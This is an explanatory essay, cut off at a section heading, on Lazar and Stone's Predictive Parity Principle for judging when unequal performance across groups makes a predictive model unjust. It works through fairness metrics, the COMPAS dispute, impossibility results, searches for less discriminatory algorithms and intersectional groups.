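# Lazar and Stone's Predictive Parity Principle: When Unequal Performance Makes a Predictive Algorithm Unjust

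## Predictions, decisions and how performance is compared across groups

Predictive models often work better for some groups than for others. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that leading facial recognition systems identified women less reliably than men and darker faces less reliably than lighter ones, with the worst results for dark-skinned women (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Algorithmic Fairness*). When is such a gap unjust? Some gaps result from carelessness or past injustice, while others are mathematically unavoidable.

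Seth Lazar and Jake Stone proposed the Predictive Parity Principle in 2023 in "On the Site of Predictive Justice", an article in the philosophy journal *Noûs*. Under this principle, a predictive model is unjust if its makers could make it work better for systematically disadvantaged groups without making it disproportionately worse for systematically advantaged ones. The principle doesn't require equal performance, so a model may work worse for a disadvantaged group and still meet the condition if every available improvement would make it disproportionately worse for advantaged groups. A model that meets the condition may still be unjust for some other reason.

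### Prediction and decision

Lazar and Stone's proposal concerns predictions, which they distinguish from decisions. Lazar's conference handout *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) defines a prediction as an inference from past experience to new cases that yields the probability of some feature. The feature can be in the present, as when a medical test estimates whether a patient has a disease today. A decision is what someone then does with the prediction.

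Suppose a risk tool predicts a defendant's behaviour before trial by giving her a score of 0.7, meaning that about seven in ten people with that score go on to reoffend. A judge then decides whether to release her, set bail or keep her in jail. Two judges can accept the same prediction and decide differently because one is more afraid of jailing people needlessly. A county might instead use the score to choose whom to offer counselling or other services, and a mistaken high score would then do her little harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some legal scholars and philosophers conclude that nobody can judge the fairness of a score without knowing its likely use.

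A decision based on a risk score usually relies on a cut-off, above which a person counts as high risk. This makes it harder to separate predictions from decisions, because most of the familiar measures of fairness apply only once someone has fixed a cut-off. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that such measures carry hidden assumptions about how bad each kind of mistake is, and that the people who build a score may not know the cut-off in advance. Anyone who wants to criticise a prediction by itself therefore has to choose her measure carefully.

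### The measures

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 defendants and flags 200 as high risk. Over the next two years, 200 of the 1,000 reoffend, including 140 whom the tool flagged and 60 whom it missed. The tool also flagged 60 people who did not reoffend and correctly left the other 740 unflagged.

The base rate is the share of the group that has the feature, here 200 in 1,000, or 0.2. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, here 880 (140 + 740) in 1,000, or 88%. Accuracy is a crude measure, because a tool that flagged nobody would be useless but still 80% accurate in this group.

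The false positive rate is the share of people without the feature whom the tool wrongly flags (60 of 800, or 7.5%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the feature whom the tool misses (60 of 200, or 30%). Both rates are calculated within groups defined by what people actually did. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who reoffended (140 of 200, or 70%).

Calibration within groups is a property of scores and needs no threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) define it roughly as the requirement that, among the people in each group who receive a score of x, a share x have the feature. If this fails, a judge has an incentive to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's group. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the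 only one of the usual statistical criteria that fairness requires. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) uses a looser version, which requires that people with the same score be equally likely to have the feature in both groups, even if that likelihood differs from the score.

A calibrated score can still be a poor one. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a bank that bases its risk estimates on an applicant's zip code and ignores everything else it knows. The estimates can be right on average for each zip code while the bank still rejects creditworthy Black applicants, much as lenders did when they redlined whole neighbourhoods. Calibration also does not guarantee equal positive predictive values. If the flagged members of one group mostly have scores near 0.9 and those of another mostly have scores near 0.6, the flag is correct more often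 in the first group, even though a given score indicates the same risk in both.

### The COMPAS dispute

These distinctions became a public matter in May 2016, when Angwin, Larson and colleagues published *Machine Bias* with the news organisation ProPublica. It examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. COMPAS uses 137 pieces of information about each defendant, but not race, as Castro points out in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*.

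For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica matched two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, to criminal records. Officials there used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica counted defendants as flagged if they scored above 4, and as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years. The tool had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (45%) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23%). But it had rated 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

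Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that unequal false positive rates are not proper evidence of bias and that predictive values should be compared instead. ProPublica's own counts support the company on that measure, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova analysed the same data and found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated, with positive predictive values about equal between the groups at any cut-off of 4 or more, but that error rates were unequal across the whole range of cut-offs.

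So both sides could be right, because they were measuring different things. ProPublica described the difference as one of standpoint. A judge, as the tool's customer, wants to know how far to trust a flag, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care how often the tool flags people like her anyway. But Castro warns that a group's false positive rate is not any one member's chance of a false flag, because a defendant's answers determine the tool's output.

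The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number who lack the feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry instead defines it as wrong flags divided by all flags, which is one minus the positive predictive value. On ProPublica's counts, that quantity is 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so a reader who used the entry's definition would find the disparity reversed.

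According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's reporters made a mistake in assembling their two-year sample that inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity in those rates that made the news remains.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the pattern in COMPAS was no accident of one product. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. The tool catches a share (1 − FNR) of the pN people who have the feature. For each of these correct flags there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, since PPV is the share of flags that are correct. Multiplying gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 −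 p)N people who lack the feature gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the term p/(1 − p) can differ between them. Different base rates then force different false positive rates. With PPV at 0.7 and FNR at 0.3 in both groups, the last two terms multiply to 0.3, and the counts are these:

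| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Have the feature | 500 | 200 |
| Lack the feature | 500 | 800 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 140 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
| Missed | 150 | 60 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 350 | 740 |
| Positive predictive value | 350/500 = 0.70 | 140/200 = 0.70 |
| False negative rate | 150/500 = 0.30 | 60/200 = 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 0.30 | 60/800 = 0.075 |
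| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Among people who lack the feature, the tool wrongly flags members of Group A at four times the rate of Group B. A developer can equalize these rates only by making the groups unequal on another measure. Raising Group B's false positive rate to 0.30, while still missing 30% of those with the feature, would mean wrongly flagging 240 people instead of 60, and only 37% of the flags in that group would be correct. Lowering Group A's rate to 0.075 while keeping PPV at 0.70 would mean missing 82.5% of the people in Group A who have the feature.

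In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the white base rate is put into the identity and the other two terms keep their values for Black defendants, the false positive rate falls from 45% to about 27%. Most of the gap that ProPublica reported would therefore have appeared even if the tool had the same predictive value and false negative rate for both groups. The remaining few points are the net effect of the higher false negative rate and slightly lower predictive value among white defendants.

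Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people who have the feature, and the same average score in both groups for people who lack it. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

The proof starts from calibration, which makes the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who have the feature. Let p be the group's base rate, y the average score of those who have the feature, and x the average score of those who lack it. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)](1 − y). For a base rate of 0.5 this gives x = 1 − y, and for a base rate of 0.2 it gives x = (1 − y)/4. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.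 Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can hold approximately only where one of the two exceptions approximately holds. The argument applies to people who assign probabilities as well as to software.

Later work has extended these results. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration, and that any two of calibration, equal error rates and equal shares of people flagged are incompatible. The paper itself generalizes from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist of them.

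The theorems do not show that a just predictive model is impossible. They rule out certain sets of equalities, and Lazar and Stone's principle requires none of those equalities. But the principle does rely on some notion of how well a model works for a group, and whether there is a disparity can depend on the measure. In the table, Group A fares worse than Group B on accuracy and false positives, but equally well on positive predictive value and misses.

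### Two meanings of "predictive parity"

Lazar and Stone's Predictive Parity Principle is easily confused with "predictive parity" in the statistical literature, which is a different thing. The statistical term usually means equal positive predictive value, which is how Chouldechova defines it and the standard on which Northpointe relied. Castro extends it to cover negative predictive values as well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry applies it to people with the same score, which brings it close to calibration. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) uses the label "Predictive Parity" for Lazar and Stone's principle.

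A model can satisfy either equal positive predictive value or the Predictive Parity Principle without satisfying the other. Suppose Group A in the table is the disadvantaged one, and the developer could add a source of data that would remove 50 of its 150 wrong flags without making anyone in Group B worse off. The current model satisfies equal positive predictive value but violates the principle. Adding the data would raise Group A's positive predictive value to 0.78 while Group B's stayed at 0.70, so the model would no longer satisfy the statistical criterion but would come closer to satisfying the principle.

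### Minimalists and maximalists

Lazar and Stone take a position between minimalists and maximalists. Minimalists, as Lazar's handout calls them, want model builders to consider only performance and leave social harms to policy-makers. Maximalists want to set aside abstract and idealised criteria and aim for a just society. Northpointe leaned towards minimalism when it defended COMPAS by arguing that the tool was informative and classified Black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate.

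The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes an argument close to the maximalist side in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He imagines that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, and argues that using the tool might still be unjust, because it is open to dispute whether the state may lock people up for crimes they have not yet committed. He makes a similar point about software that screens job applicants. Vendors advertise it as unbiased but offer no good evidence that it predicts who will do the job well, and a tool that is equally worthless for every group could pass a comparison between groups. Narayanan still accepts unequal error rates as a possible symptom of discrimination in the wider system, but he objects to treating equal rates as a target. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) similarly uses a concern for social justice to guide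 when formal measures are appropriate, so pure maximalists may be rarer than the handout's sketch suggests.

Lazar and Stone agree in part with both the minimalists and the maximalists. Like the minimalists, they think that predictions need their own assessment, and that making it is properly the job of the engineers who build the models. But they deny that this assessment can be purely a matter of accuracy and evidence. Like the maximalists, they hold that injustice in the surrounding society bears on that assessment, though they are wary of engineers using a model to implement their own idea of a just society. Their central claim, stated in the published abstract of *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, is that a model can be morally criticized for performing differently for systematically disadvantaged groups, independently of its downstream effects. If they are right, a critic could fault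 a set of risk scores before any judge had acted on them.

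## What the principle says

In the conference handout *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar says a model's predictions are just "only if its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups cannot be improved" unless the model becomes disproportionately worse for groups that are systematically advantaged. Loi and colleagues quote a slightly different version, which has "algorithm" instead of "model" and omits "systematically" both times.

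The first change could mislead, because "algorithm" can also mean the procedure that trains a model. The same procedure, applied to two sets of records, can produce one model that serves a group well and another that serves it badly. Dropping "systematically" matters more. Left-handed people are at a disadvantage if a bank checks signatures with software trained on right-handed people's signatures, and the shorter version would seem to cover them. The handout's version covers only groups whose disadvantage extends across their society's institutions, though it is hard to say which groups those are. Loi and colleagues discuss background injustice immediately afterwards, so they probably meant to shorten the principle without changing its meaning.

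A model M fails the condition if its makers could have used another model, M*, that performs better for systematically disadvantaged groups (D), and if any resulting loss to systematically advantaged groups (A) is not disproportionate to D's gain. To apply this condition, a critic has to know what counts as better performance, which alternatives the makers had, and when a loss is disproportionate. Disproportionate loss needs a separate discussion, so the examples below use losses that are clearly trivial or clearly excessive.

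### Necessary but not sufficient

The words "only if" make the principle a necessary condition, so satisfying it does not prove a model just. Suppose an employer buys software that rates job applicants from thirty-second videos, but neither the videos nor anything else the employer could find out has any bearing on how well people will do the job. The ratings don't predict performance, and nobody can make them more accurate for any group. The model therefore satisfies the principle, but that is no reason to think it just.

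In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher distinguishes two uses of fairness criteria. Auditors who fault a system for violating a criterion treat the criterion as necessary for fairness. Developers who train a system to satisfy a criterion, and take the result to be fair, treat it as sufficient. Lazar and Stone's principle supports only the first use. Fleisher thinks that the usual statistical criteria are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that violating one is at most evidence of unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes measures that constitute unfairness from measures that only suggest it. Lazar and Stone's principle, as worded, makes the stronger kind of claim, that a model that fails to meet it is unjust and not just suspect. A single convincing case of a fair model that fails to meet the principle would therefore refute it.

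The size of the gap between groups does not determine whether a model satisfies the principle. A speech recogniser might transcribe 95% of words correctly for advantaged speakers and 60% for disadvantaged ones. It still passes if the only way to gain one point for disadvantaged speakers would lower accuracy for advantaged speakers by thirty points. But a model that is 80% accurate for both groups fails if its makers could raise accuracy for the disadvantaged group to 85% without making anyone worse off.

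Levelling down does not help a model satisfy the principle. Fleisher describes cases in which a developer equalizes false positive rates by making a risk score less accurate, which leaves some people worse off and does nothing for those who were already badly served. A rule that required only equal rates would permit this. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for D and 90% accurate for A, and its accuracy for D could be raised to 85% without any sacrifice. If its developers instead lower its accuracy for A to 80%, they could still make that improvement for D, so the new model violates the principle for the same reason the old one did.

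### What counts as better performance

Loi and colleagues use a difference in false positive rates as their example of a performance gap. But these rates depend on the cut-off, and a higher cut-off tends to lower the false positive rate and raise the false negative rate.

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 members of a disadvantaged group. Six hundred score 0.1, and 60 of them have the feature. Another 300 score 0.4, and 120 of them have it. The remaining 100 score 0.7, and 70 of them have it. So the scores are calibrated, and 250 people have the feature in all. The official who uses the tool can flag either everyone who scores at least 0.4 or only those who score 0.7.

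| Measure | Flag at 0.4 or more | Flag at 0.7 only |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 210/750 = 28% | 30/750 = 4% |
| False negative rate | 60/250 = 24% | 180/250 = 72% |
| Positive predictive value | 190/400 = 47.5% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Accuracy | 730/1,000 = 73% | 790/1,000 = 79% |

The higher cut-off improves the tool's performance for this group on three of the measures but makes it much worse on the fourth. "Improved" therefore has no definite meaning here until someone chooses a measure. Even adding up the errors requires deciding how bad a miss is compared with a wrong flag. If they are equally bad, the higher cut-off is better, with 210 errors against 270. If a miss is twice as bad, the lower cut-off is better, with a weighted total of 330 against 390. The two cut-offs are equally good when a miss is one and a half times as bad as a wrong flag.

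Some performance measures would also make the principle absurd. If only the false positive rate mattered, a developer could always reduce D's rate to zero by flagging none of its members, so any model that wrongly flagged even one of them would violate the principle.

Fleisher describes a city that wants to know which houses need their lead paint removed. Lead paint in a missed house may poison a child, while removal is fairly cheap, so the city's system gives every house the top score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a 10 means a higher risk for them than for white homeowners. Fleisher considers the system perfectly fair and uses it as a counterexample to calibration. Whether it is also a counterexample to Lazar and Stone's principle depends on what performance means. If it means missing as few dangerous houses as possible, the system satisfies the principle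 because it is perfect and nobody can improve it. If it means telling risky houses from safe ones, the system is useless, and it would fail the principle because even a list of building dates would probably improve it for Black homeowners without making it worse for anyone else.

A defender of the principle could reply that the measure should reflect what the scores are for, but then the assessment would depend on the decision as well, when it was supposed to concern only the prediction. A better reply seems to be that the city's uniform 10 is a decision to treat every house, written as a score, rather than a prediction, since the city has inferred nothing about any particular house.

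In the cut-off example, moving the cut-off changed nobody's score, so it is odd to describe the change as a better or worse prediction. One remedy is to count a change as an improvement only if it reduces some kind of error without increasing another. This excludes most changes of cut-off, but it leaves many pairs of models unranked. Another remedy, which Lazar's handout suggests, is to compare models over a range of reasonable cut-offs. Both still require a choice of measure. In *Informational Richness and its Impact on Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello and Gong simulated what happens when an algorithm gets richer information about people, a clear case of better prediction. Accuracy and equality of positive predictive value both improved, but equality of error rates did not improve as much.

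### Which improvements are available

Whether a model "cannot be improved" depends on which alternatives its makers could have chosen. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a useful way to sort these alternatives by dividing a model's error for each group into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible use of the recorded variables. Bias, in this technical sense, comes from using a type of model that cannot fit the group's pattern, such as a straight line for a curved relationship. Variance comes from which examples happened to be in the training sample, and it is often larger for a group with few records.

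A more flexible type of model can reduce bias, more records can reduce variance, and only new variables can reduce noise. Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model without further information can equalize their expected errors only by adding bias or variance for one of them, which makes its predictions for that group worse than they need to be.

Suppose a model is wrong about 25% of a disadvantaged group, with 15 percentage points due to noise, 4 to bias and 6 to variance. If its makers must keep the same data and type of model, they can do little to reduce the error, and the model more or less passes. If they may switch to another type of model, they could remove up to 4 points by reducing bias. New records could remove up to 6 more by reducing variance. A new sensor might remove some of the 15 points of noise, as when a better camera records detail in darker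 skin that the old one lost. Whether the model passes therefore depends on what a critic thinks its makers could have been expected to try. A model that passes in the year of its release may also fail five years later because better data have become available.

If the set included everything possible, almost nothing would pass, because a model can in principle be improved as long as anyone can collect another record. Chen and colleagues find that error tends to fall with the number of records n along a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where δ is the part that more records cannot remove. For example, if α = 2, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.10, the error is 20% with 400 records, 15% with 1,600 and 12.5% with 6,400. Each fourfold increase in data halves the removable part of the error but never brings it to zero.

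The same problem arises in research on American discrimination law. A firm there can be liable if it refuses a "less discriminatory alternative", meaning a policy that would serve its business equally well with less disparity between groups. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) applies this rule to prediction. It relies on model multiplicity, which means that many models can be equally accurate overall while making different mistakes about different people. Unless a company already has the one with the least disparity, a search can almost certainly find a better one. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends a wider search, in which developers compare whole families of models before they start adjusting one.

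These results carry over to Lazar and Stone's principle only in part. The legal work usually concerns differences in how often groups get the job or the loan, not in how well a model predicts for them. And if two models make the same total number of errors, one can do better for D only by doing worse for someone else. With 1,000 members of D and 9,000 members of A, moving 90 errors from D to A raises accuracy for D by 9 percentage points and lowers it for A by one. Multiplicity makes it hard for a developer to claim that nothing could have been done, but helping D may have meant less accurate predictions for others.

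Laufer and Raghavan (2024) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely quantitative definition can settle where the search should stop, and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. Part of the reason is that a fair comparison needs held-out data, meaning records not used in training. With hindsight, a critic can always construct a model that fits the known cases very well but would do badly on new ones.

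Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, turn reasonableness into a stopping rule for one kind of search, in which a developer retrains a model repeatedly and keeps the best result. The developer may stop when the expected improvement from another model is worth no more than the cost of training it. If each retraining costs $500 and a percentage point of improvement is worth $10,000, she may stop once she expects no more than a twentieth of a point from the next attempt. She doesn't know the true expected improvement, so Hays and colleagues prove an upper bound that holds with high probability and could be shown to a court. On public data about credit and housing, the expected gain fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases fewer than ten were enough.

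"Cannot be improved" is best taken to mean that no reasonable effort would have produced a better model for the disadvantaged group on acceptable terms. This reading would make the principle usable. It also fits Lazar's emphasis, in the handout, on *avoidable* underperformance, since in ordinary speech a shortfall is not avoidable merely because an endless search would have reduced it.

### Costs that the wording leaves out

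That reading adds a consideration that the text of the principle does not mention. As worded, the principle excuses a developer from improving a model for D only if performance for A would decline disproportionately, regardless of the money, privacy or delay involved. Yet Chen and colleagues emphasize that fairer predictions often require investment in data and development, not a loss of accuracy. Suppose a hospital could improve performance for disadvantaged patients by one point by spending its whole annual budget on new records. If it declined to, it would fail the literal test, because the spending would not make predictions worse for its advantaged patients.

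The omission can also hurt the people the principle is meant to favour. Di Bello and Gong decline to recommend gathering extra data only about selected groups, since this may increase surveillance of already marginalised communities. If only predictive performance counts, a developer would have to collect the data anyway.

Where these costs are hard limits, they can be added without changing the principle. If a sensor does not exist, or the law forbids a kind of record, the improvement is not available and the original wording covers the case. Costs that come in degrees are harder to add. Suppose $1 million would buy ten points of accuracy for D in one project and a tenth of a point in another. Most people would think the money well spent in the first and wasted in the second, but a test of availability based only on price must treat the two alike. A test that also includes the gain weighs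 costs against benefits, as Hays and colleagues' ratio c/b does explicitly. The handout's wording provides for such weighing only when the cost is a loss of performance for A.

So the principle needs an amendment here. A model would be just only if nobody could improve it for D without a disproportionate loss of performance for A *or some other disproportionate cost*. The amended principle is more plausible, but it is also more lenient towards developers, who can now argue that improving a model would be too expensive. American regulators have found it hard to say when to accept that defense. In 2020 the Department of Housing and Urban Development stressed that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" for a less discriminatory policy. In 2023 it held that some added cost does not by itself rule out such a policy.

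### Must the disadvantaged group be worse served?

Suppose a model is 90% accurate for a disadvantaged group D and 85% accurate for an advantaged group A, and its makers could raise D's accuracy to 93% with almost no downside. Taken literally, the principle makes this model unjust, since its wording doesn't require D to do worse than A. The Stanford Encyclopedia's paraphrase calls a model unfair if two conditions both hold: it is less accurate for disadvantaged groups than for advantaged ones, and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged groups. On this comparative reading, the model is not unfair, because it is already more accurate for D.

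| Accuracy for D | Accuracy for A | Best available change | Literal reading | Comparative reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | D gains 5 points, A loses nothing | Fails | Fails |
| 60% | 95% | D gains 1 point, A loses 30 | Passes | Passes |
| 90% | 85% | D gains 3 points, A loses almost nothing | Fails | Passes |
| 80% | 80%, degraded from 90% | D gains 5 points, A returns to 90% | Fails | Passes |

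Much of what Lazar and Stone say elsewhere fits the comparative reading. In the abstract of *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, the ground for criticism is "differential model performance". In the handout, they write of "relative underperformance" and start by observing that the tools people use to represent the world tend to work better for those who are better off. The law offers a parallel. Hays and colleagues assume, in setting up their measure, that discrimination against a protected group is no concern when that group is selected more often than the others. It also sounds strange to tell the people a model serves worst, at 85%, that the model is unjust to somebody else.

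But the fourth row of the table is a serious problem for the comparative reading. The model now passes only because its makers made it worse for A, and it is no better for D. A principle meant to protect disadvantaged groups should not allow this. The reading's demands also change awkwardly at the point of equality, since the makers must adopt every easy improvement if the model serves D a tenth of a point worse than A, but need not adopt any if it serves D a tenth of a point better.

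The comparative reading also depends heavily on the choice of measure. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS had a slightly higher positive predictive value for Black defendants than for white ones. A critic who relied on that measure would have to drop her complaint on the comparative reading, whether or not the tool could work better for Black defendants. On the literal reading, she could still ask whether it could, though the measure would determine what counts as an improvement.

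The literal reading is better because it follows the text and does not count levelling down as an improvement. It also fits the prescription in Lazar's handout to prioritise performance for disadvantaged groups, since a group can be given priority even when it is not behind. The comparative passages can then bear on how serious an injustice is. The handout treats the degree of avoidable underperformance as one thing that makes predictive injustice worse, so the model at 90% and 85% might count as only slightly unjust. The choice of reading matters only when the model performs at least as well for D as for A, so it does not affect the verdict in the disputes over facial recognition and over false positives in COMPAS, where performance is worse for D.

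### Situated, and political rather than welfarist

The handout describes the principle as situated, by which Lazar means that it depends on a context of background injustice. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lazar and Stone write that such a context can give people "reasons to care about differential model performance" that would not apply "in every logically possible world". Most statistical criteria are supposed to apply to any two groups. *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* says that researchers usually devise them by building metrics for disparities that they think ought not to exist. Lazar and Stone's principle does not apply to every pair of groups. If a lottery divided people into two groups this morning, a model that predicts badly for one of them may be a poor model, but it does not violate the principle, because neither group is systematically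 disadvantaged.

Loi and colleagues illustrate the idea with two societies that use the same model. In both, the model makes more mistakes about the disadvantaged group, by the same margin, but that group suffers greater structural injustice in the second society. On their reading of Lazar and Stone, this makes the gap more troubling in the second society. The principle as worded doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a group either counts as systematically disadvantaged or doesn't. The wording determines only whether there is a failure, though the degree of background injustice also affects how wrong that failure is.

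Lazar also calls the principle political, not welfarist. A welfarist judges an arrangement by how well people's lives go, so a welfarist version of the principle would presumably favour whoever is worst off, for whatever reason. "Political" suggests that a group's claim to better predictions comes from its position in an unjust social order. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, takes a related approach based on relational equality, the view that equality is a matter of how people relate to one another. She concludes that equal accuracy is not enough for equal justice. Lazar and Stone don't ask for equal accuracy either, though they still judge algorithms by their predictive performance.

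The two approaches prioritize different people. A welfarist would probably give priority to a man from an advantaged group who has a painful and very rare disease over a wealthy surgeon from a racial group that her society treats unjustly, because his life is going worse. Under Lazar and Stone's principle, a face recognition system is unjust if its makers could cheaply improve it for the surgeon's group, however well her own life is going. The man's illness gives him no comparable claim unless his society also systematically disadvantages people with such diseases.

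## Which groups count, and how a disparity is verified in small ones

To apply the principle, a critic must know which groups in her society are systematically disadvantaged. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar notes that he and Stone do not settle what makes a group salient, meaning socially significant enough to count. They also leave open how to treat intersectionality, the way disadvantages combine in people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

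The principle can't apply to every possible group, because any imperfect model performs terribly for the group made up of everyone it gets wrong. Stewart (2022) proves in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* that only a perfect model can be calibrated for every possible way of dividing people up. Lazar and Stone's principle avoids this problem because it covers only groups that society already treats unjustly, and the people a model gets wrong are not such a group. But the groups that qualify can change. Stewart borrows two examples from the economist Amartya Sen. People who wear size 8 shoes might come to see themselves as a group if such shoes became scarce, and so might people born between nine and ten in the morning if a superstitious ruler took away their freedoms. The ruler's victims would probably count as systematically disadvantaged in Lazar and Stone's sense, while people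 who merely can't find shoes would not.

Public opinion gives only partial guidance. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), 81.6% of participants named racial minorities as marginalised, but only 15.6% named people on low incomes and 12.8% named LGBTQ+ people. More liberal participants were more likely to name each of these groups, at least when the study concerned hiring. Participants who didn't mention a group may still consider it disadvantaged, but a developer who relied on these answers might well overlook people on low incomes. Official lists can omit them too. Facebook's advertising policy, which Stewart quotes, forbids discrimination on a dozen or so grounds, from race to genetic condition, but not on income or class.

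Two auditors could agree about all of a model's predictions and still disagree about whether it violates the principle, because they started with different lists of groups. Someone has to draw up the list, and that requires a view about which parts of society are unjust. This is awkward for Lazar and Stone, who don't want engineers to impose their own idea of a just society.

### Combinations of groups

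Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term "intersectionality", illustrated it with a lawsuit that Stewart also discusses. General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off workers by seniority. Five Black women sued. The court let them claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination, because it feared that recognising combinations would open "the hackneyed Pandora's box". It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964.

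A predictive model can have the same problem. Suppose an auditor tests one on 1,300 people and counts the correct predictions:

| | Ethnic minority | Ethnic majority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 of 100 (50%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Men | 270 of 300 (90%) | 450 of 600 (75%) | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| Everyone | 320 of 400 (80%) | 720 of 900 (80%) | 1,040 of 1,300 (80%) |

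The model is 80% accurate for women, for men, for the minority and for the majority, but no better than a coin toss for minority women. It gets about 50 of the 100 minority women right, 30 fewer than it would at 80% accuracy. The averages for women and for the minority stay at 80% because the model gets 30 extra predictions right for majority women and 30 extra for minority men. To keep the averages for men and for the majority at 80% too, it must get 30 fewer right for majority men. There are 600 majority men, so their accuracy is only five percentage points lower.

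Stewart shows that the usual fairness criteria all allow this. A model can satisfy calibration, or equal false positive and false negative rates, for women and men and also for Black and white people, and still violate the same criterion for the four combinations of sex and race. In one of his examples, a model scores eight people, two from each combination. It is perfect for Black men and white women, but gives every Black woman and white man a score of one half, whether or not they have the feature. Stewart measures error rates by average scores, so both kinds of error are 25% for each sex and each race, but 50% for Black women and white men and zero for the other two combinations.

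Stewart proves that if a model satisfies one of these criteria for every combination, it also satisfies it for the larger groups, because a larger group's rate is an average of the rates of its parts. A similar argument applies to Lazar and Stone's principle. A change that makes a model three points more accurate for women must make it at least three points more accurate for some subgroup of women. So checking the combinations would also reveal any improvement available for women as a whole, as long as every subgroup of women counts as disadvantaged.

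Checking only the larger groups can miss large changes within them. Suppose the developers of the model in the table find an alternative that is right about 70 of the 100 minority women, but only 250 of the 300 majority women and 250 of the 300 minority men. Accuracy is still 80% for women and for the minority, so a critic who considers only these two groups would see no improvement. A critic who also counts minority women as a group would see their accuracy rise by 20 points, while accuracy for majority women and minority men falls by about seven points each.

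### When disadvantaged groups compete

It is hard to say whether the principle requires the developers to adopt this alternative, because applying it means weighing gains for disadvantaged groups against losses for advantaged ones. Majority women and minority men are each advantaged in one way and disadvantaged in another.

If the principle applies to each disadvantaged group separately, developers may have no just model to choose. Suppose disabled people and a religious minority are both plainly disadvantaged. One model is 80% accurate for disabled people and 70% accurate for the religious minority, the only alternative reverses those figures, and both models are 90% accurate for everyone else. Both models are then unjust, because switching from either to the other would improve accuracy for one disadvantaged group without reducing it for anyone advantaged.

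One remedy is to count a change as an improvement only if no disadvantaged group loses by it. Both models then pass, but a tiny loss for disabled people would block a huge gain for the religious minority. Another remedy is to add up the correct predictions for all disadvantaged people. This favours large groups, and minority women would often lose out to women in general.

The amended principle offers a better solution. It excuses developers from improvements that have "some other disproportionate cost", which can include a loss for another disadvantaged group. Taking ten points from disabled people to give ten to the religious minority would presumably be disproportionate, so both models pass, but taking one point to give twenty might not be. The principle's wording doesn't distinguish degrees of disadvantage, so it leaves open whether a group that suffers several kinds of injustice has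 a stronger claim than a group that suffers one.

### Too few people to test

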